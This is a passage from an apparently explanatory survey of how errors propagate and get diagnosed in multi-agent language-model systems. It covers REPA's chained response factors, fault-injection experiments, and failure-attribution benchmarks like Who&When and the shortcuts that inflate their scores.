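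Jamshidi and colleagues ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. For these results they planted no error and scored the mistakes the agents made on their own. The average score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains and from 0.422 to 0.272 in the three-agent chains. They conclude that passing a text from agent to agent reduces hallucination.

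Their tables suggest a simpler explanation. GPT-5.3's average score is 0.417564, exactly the average for the first agents, and LLaMA-3-70B's is 0.272413, exactly the average for the third agents. Evidently GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The fall in the score could come from the refinement or from the change of model, and these chains can't separate the two.

The equation doesn't fit the averages with a constant α either. In a stable chain, each change should be α times the previous one, and therefore smaller. If the order of models was fixed, the second agents in the three-agent chains averaged about 0.352. In that case, the average score fell by 0.071 at the first handoff and 0.079 at the second, which gives an α of about 1.12, outside the stable range. Jamshidi and colleagues allow α to differ between agents, and it probably does with a different model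 at each position, but a separate α for each agent can fit almost any sequence of three scores.

Part of the improvement in the hallucination score came from deleting claims. As single claims passed from one agent to the next, 54.6% of the transitions were corrections or weakenings, 7.3% were amplifications, and 15.2% were claims that disappeared or that an agent spoiled by overcorrecting. Factual accuracy in the three-agent chains fell from 0.789 to 0.769 while the hallucination score was also falling.

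This is consistent with the spread that Xie and colleagues measured, because an average over all the claims in a text can fall even if one false claim survives every handoff. The wrong founding year would barely change the score of a long report. To test whether the handoffs themselves reduce errors, an experimenter could run the same three models in all six orders and check whether the score still falls when GPT-5.3 goes last.

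## Predicting network-wide error from measurements of single agents

Testing an equation like Jamshidi and colleagues' requires measuring the fraction of the error that each agent carries over in some runs, then using those fractions to predict the error in other runs. Yu and colleagues do this with a model called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents). They measure how strongly each agent reacts to altered text, then chain these measurements together to predict how much the network's final output will change.

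### From an agent's input to its output

Yu and colleagues pair each faulty run with a matched clean run. A language-model judge scores how much each agent's input differs between the two runs, and then how much its output differs, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the altered register entry gives the researcher's input a change score of 0.8, and the researcher's notes score 0.72. The researcher's response factor is 0.72/0.8 = 0.9, so it passes on nine tenths of the change.

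Since an agent may read several texts at once, REPA also needs factors for how those texts combine. With a single kind of error, the equations for agent $v$ are

$$x_v^{\text{in}} = b_v\,z + \sum_u a_{vu}\,x_u^{\text{out}}, \qquad x_v^{\text{out}} = m_v\,x_v^{\text{in}}$$

Here $z$ is the change where the error enters the network, and $b_v$ is how strongly this change directly affects agent $v$'s input. Each $a_{vu}$ is how strongly a change in agent $u$'s output affects agent $v$'s input, and $m_v$ is agent $v$'s response factor.

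In the company report chain, the error enters at the researcher, and each later agent reads only its predecessor's text, so $b$ for the researcher and every $a$ can be set to 1. If the researcher, writer and checker have response factors of 0.9, 0.5 and 1.0, an input change of 0.8 becomes

$$0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 1.0 = 0.36$$

The writer halves the change, perhaps because it often leaves the founding year out of the draft. The checker corrects nothing.

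Now suppose the checker also reads the researcher's notes. The draft has a change of 0.36 and the notes have a change of 0.72. Adding them in full would give 1.08, which is above the maximum score, so each text has to count for less. With a factor of 0.5 for each, the two routes contribute

$$\underbrace{0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1.0}_{\text{through the writer: } 0.18} \;+\; \underbrace{0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 1.0}_{\text{straight to the checker: } 0.36} \;=\; 0.54$$

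The extra link raises the final change from 0.36 to 0.54 because the notes contain more of the error than the draft does.

### Loops and several kinds of error

Like *ValueFlow*, REPA unrolls a loop into a sequence of calls, which is finite because the number of rounds is limited. REPA gives each call its own factors.

The full model also tracks four kinds of error: factual errors, hallucination, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance to the task. Each change score becomes a list of four numbers, and each factor a matrix, a table of numbers that can convert a change in one kind of error into a change in another. For example, a writer that reads a false founding year may also invent an anniversary party. Its matrix might convert a factual change of 0.8 into a factual change of 0.4 and a hallucination change of 0.16. Yu and colleagues describe the numbers in these matrices as predictive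 associations, so they don't prove that one kind of error causes another.

The prediction for the whole network is

$$\hat{\mathbf y} = C\,(I + W + W^2 + \dots + W^L)\,M B\,\mathbf z$$

The terms apply from right to left. $B$ puts the planted change $\mathbf z$ into the inputs of the agents that receive it directly, and $M$ applies those agents' responses. Each multiplication by $W$ then carries the change one link further, through the next agent's input and response. The sum adds the effects along routes of every length up to $L$, the longest in the run, and $C$ picks out the final output. Because the sum is finite, the model doesn't need a threshold above which errors grow endlessly, and it can handle one-way chains, where the shortcut based on the spectral radius fails.

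Yu and colleagues estimate the matrices with ridge regression, which finds the entries that best reproduce the measured changes while penalising large values. They also require every entry to be zero or positive. They fit the model using what each agent actually read, but when it predicts a new run, it starts from only the planted change and uses its own predictions for everything downstream. If it predicts 0.72 for the researcher's notes and the real figure is 0.60, the writer's factor of 0.5 reduces the mistake from 0.12 to 0.06. An agent that amplifies errors would also amplify the mistake.

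Yu and colleagues measure single agents, but they do so inside the running network and fit separate matrices for each model, workflow and call. REPA can therefore predict error on new questions in a familiar workflow. Predicting the effect of an untried link would require knowing how the checker combines two texts, which can't be learned from the fit for the old chain.

### Good rankings and rough amounts

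The main test used HotpotQA questions that were not used for fitting, and the same six workflows and three Qwen models as the exposure experiment. Yu and colleagues compared REPA with three simpler methods that predict the final change directly from the planted one. The rank correlation is 1 if a method puts the experimental conditions in exactly the right order, from least to most affected, and about 0 if its order is unrelated to the real one. The average miss is the mean absolute difference between predicted and measured change scores.

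| Method | What it fits | Rank correlation | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | One factor for all errors | 0.25, 0.04, 0.27 | 0.29, 0.27, 0.27 |
| Diagonal | One factor for each kind of error | 0.44, 0.09, 0.28 | 0.28, 0.26, 0.26 |
| Direct regression | One matrix from start to finish | 0.58, 0.46, 0.36 | 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 |
| REPA | Matrices for every call, chained together | 0.84, 0.85, 0.83 | 0.24, 0.23, 0.22 |

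(Each cell lists Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-122B in that order.)

REPA ranks the conditions much better than direct regression does, but its average prediction error is only 8% to 12% smaller. If the true change is 0.36, a typical error of 0.24 would put the prediction at 0.12 or 0.60. REPA is therefore more useful for deciding which part of a network to check first than for deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

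REPA's ranking advantage may also come less from the chaining than it seems, because REPA takes into account where the error enters, while direct regression fits one matrix to all entry points in a workflow. In the company report chain, a planted change shrinks to 0.45 of its size if it enters at the researcher and 0.5 if it enters at the writer, but keeps its full size if it enters at the checker. A single factor fitted to all three would be about 0.65. Since exposing every agent did far more damage than exposing one, knowing the entry point should help a lot with the ranking. A direct regression fitted separately for each entry point would show how much the chaining adds, but the comparison doesn't include one.

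### Disagreement, votes and the linear model

If the injector alters only the message to the writer, a checker that also reads the researcher's notes receives two different years and may detect the conflict. REPA has no term for disagreement between texts, so it multiplies the total input change by the same response factor whether the texts conflict or agree. Because no entry can be negative, a clean copy adds nothing to the predicted error but cannot reduce it.

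Two planted errors can't cancel in the model for the same reason. If one error adds nine years to the founding date and another makes the writer add nine years to the company's age, the final age might be correct, but REPA would predict a larger change than for either error alone.

Linear models have a different problem with a majority vote of five agents, where the answer changes only when at least three votes are faulty. A model that gives each faulty vote a weight of 0.2 predicts changes of 0.2 for one faulty vote, 0.6 for three and 1.0 for five, but the real changes are 0, 1 and 1. The model never ranks a smaller effect above a larger one here, but its first two predictions are off by 0.2 and 0.4. This may partly explain why REPA's rankings are much more accurate than the amounts it predicts.

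### What the change score measures

A report can differ from the reference run without being worse. If the writer misreads the register in the reference run and gives 1968, the planted 1987 replaces one wrong year with another, but the score still records a change. Fault-free networks were often wrong, and in the repair experiment those on Qwen2.5-14B answered only about 32% of the questions correctly. Yu and colleagues say that the scores describe responses to planted errors and aren't probabilities of failure. Their judge also grades the severity of the errors in each run, which helps to distinguish damage from correction, but the main prediction is about the amount of change.

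The scores behind the predictions also come from an older protocol, which the judge audit doesn't cover. The judge received information about the planted error and an instruction not to use it as evidence, so it wasn't fully blind. All four prediction methods used the same scores, so the comparison between them is probably more reliable than the scores themselves. But if the information affected scores differently depending on the entry point, REPA would benefit more than the methods that ignore the entry point.

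### Ten subjects and a hundred measurements

To see whether the predictions hold for other subjects, Yu and colleagues built ErrPropBench-10. It has 1,500 questions from ten domains: HotpotQA, two similar question sets, and seven subjects such as DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each domain has 100 questions for fitting, 20 for validation and 30 for testing.

REPA's rank correlation varied from 0.50 to 0.93 across the domains, with an average of 0.81, and its average miss varied from 0.02 to 0.49. Domains with fairly high rank correlations could still differ widely in average miss. DNA had a rank correlation of 0.93 and an average miss of 0.02, while the figures for photosynthesis were 0.82 and 0.39. The average miss tended to be smaller in domains where the model answered more questions correctly, with a correlation of −0.55, but with only ten domains, a correlation that strong would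 arise by chance about one time in ten.

Yu and colleagues recommend about 100 measurements per agent as a practical default. When they resampled their data for six agents, the estimated response varied over a range 19% to 24% as wide with 100 measurements as with five, and 16% to 19% as wide with 150.

But the range for almost any average narrows with the square root of the number of measurements. By that rule alone, the range would shrink to 22% of its five-measurement width at 100 measurements and 18% at 150, so the result reveals little about agents in particular. These relative widths also don't show whether the range is narrow enough to be useful. And this test measured change by counting the sentences that two texts share instead of using the judge, so a harmless rewording of every sentence would count as a complete change.

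### Finding and repairing a disabled agent

Yu and colleagues also used the idea in reverse, to find the agent where a problem began. Suppose somebody disables the researcher so it returns only a placeholder. The writer then has no facts and returns a placeholder too, as does the checker. All three have changed equally, so picking the agent with the largest change doesn't identify the source.

REPA's rule subtracts from each agent's decline the part explained by the declines of the agents before it. If the researcher, writer and checker each have a decline of 1, on a scale from 0 (no decline) to 1 (complete failure), and each agent passes on 0.9 of its decline, then the writer and checker each have an unexplained decline of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The researcher's unexplained decline is 1.0 because no agent comes before it, so the rule identifies the researcher as the source of the error.

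This rule found the disabled agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for picking the largest local change. It also had fewer false positives (5% compared with 23%). However, Yu and colleagues always disabled the first agent, so blaming the first agent every time would have scored 100%. This also made the test easier for a rule that subtracts upstream effects, because the first agent has nothing upstream.

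The test doesn't cover plausible errors either. It used a simpler model than the four-channel one, with a judge that recorded only whether each agent had produced something substantive, so a report with the wrong founding year would have passed. Yu and colleagues call the finding exploratory.

The repair experiment varied the position of the fault by disabling one or two agents in each of six workflows. Each repair method could then restore one agent's original instructions. Accuracy was about 17% without a repair and 31% when REPA chose the agent, close to the 32% of the healthy networks. Accuracy was lower when the method chose an agent at random, always chose the last agent, or chose the agent with the largest local change.

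This is strong evidence that subtracting upstream effects helps to locate a missing function. But REPA needed a healthy run of the same question for comparison, and that run already contains the healthy network's answer. The method therefore seems better suited to testing a network after a software update, when old runs are available, than to diagnosing a failure on a new question. The repair was also unusually easy, because the experimenters had removed the original instructions on purpose and could simply restore them.

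In a separate test without planted errors, the researchers gave retrieved documents to one agent chosen by REPA. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval, and the system used 16% more tokens (the units of text that models process). Giving the documents to every agent used far more tokens and improved accuracy on two of the three models, but did 4 points worse on Qwen3.5-122B. The test didn't include a randomly chosen agent for comparison, so it shows that giving the documents to one agent can be enough, but not that REPA chose the best agent.

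### Working backward from a failed run

In a fault-injection experiment, the experimenter plants a known fault and observes its effects. A developer whose network has produced a bad report has to work backward to the cause, which may be something nobody thought to plant, often without a fault-free run for comparison. Developers usually give the log to a language model and ask which agent caused the failure and at which step.

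The standard test for tracing a failure to the agent and step responsible is Who&When, the 2025 benchmark by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, which has 184 failed runs. Results have improved since the original 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for the step. On the runs from automatically generated networks, the method in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), running on Claude Opus 5, named the right agent in 71.2% of cases and the right step in 55.2%. The same model scored 54.4% and 42.4% when it simply read the log one step at a time, so the method added 16.8 and 12.8 percentage points. On runs from hand-built networks, the method named the right agent in 63.8% of cases but the right step in only 29.3%.

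Part of the difficulty is that the Who&When logs contain each agent's outputs but not its inputs. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of the failures impossible to attribute reliably. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with complete inputs and outputs. With the complete logs, their default method identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Removing the inputs and system descriptions lowered these figures to about 54% and 17%. Rerunning the network from the suspected step to test each explanation raised them to 66.7% and 33.3%. In all these tests, the model was given the correct answer to the task. When it wasn't given the answer, rerunning identified the right step in 27.6% of cases.

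Rerunning can also show whether the labelled step mattered. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted single coding agents from many points in failed runs and estimated the chance of success from each. They had asked four strong models to mark the first mistake in each run, but at 66% of the marked steps, the chance of success didn't fall. The agent might already have been heading for failure, or it might still have had time to recover. The newest judge models also found mistakes in 18 of 20 successful runs, so a mistake found in a log isn't necessarily the cause of a failure.

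### Planted faults as an answer key

Planting an error can give a failed run a known cause, which natural failures lack. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs. To create each one, its developers replayed the first part of a successful run exactly, planted an error and let the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the runs that the error turned from success to failure. This method gives much better evidence that the labelled step caused the failure than an annotator's reading of the log does.

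The planted errors, however, can be too easy to recognise. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that found the planted step in all 311 runs of one agent system and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another. GPT-4.1, reading the whole log, found it in 58.8% of the first system's runs. The classifier looks at one step at a time and can't check whether a statement contradicts an earlier one, so it shouldn't be able to find most errors.

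That system also had a more obvious clue. The developers planted an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, and when the run resumed, the later steps contained no written reasoning. In 310 of 311 runs, the last step with any reasoning was therefore the faulty one. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers filled in reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, lost about 4. A high score on this part of the benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model can diagnose failures. (When *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) used the benchmark, it left out the single-agent runs because attribution on them was nearly saturated.)

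The ranking of detectors on planted errors can reverse on natural ones. On another benchmark, AFTraj, GPT-4.1 and a word-based classifier given only the current turn each found 50.3% of 163 errors. The classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. The two groups also contain different kinds of task, so the origin of the error may not explain the whole reversal.

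The same problem could affect experiments that work forward. An agent may reject planted text because its style is unusual, not because the agent checked the facts. An experimenter can test for this by training a simple classifier to detect altered messages, judging each message on its own. If the classifier can flag messages with wrong dates that nobody could recognise without the register, the injector has probably left some other clue, and the agents may be reacting to it too.
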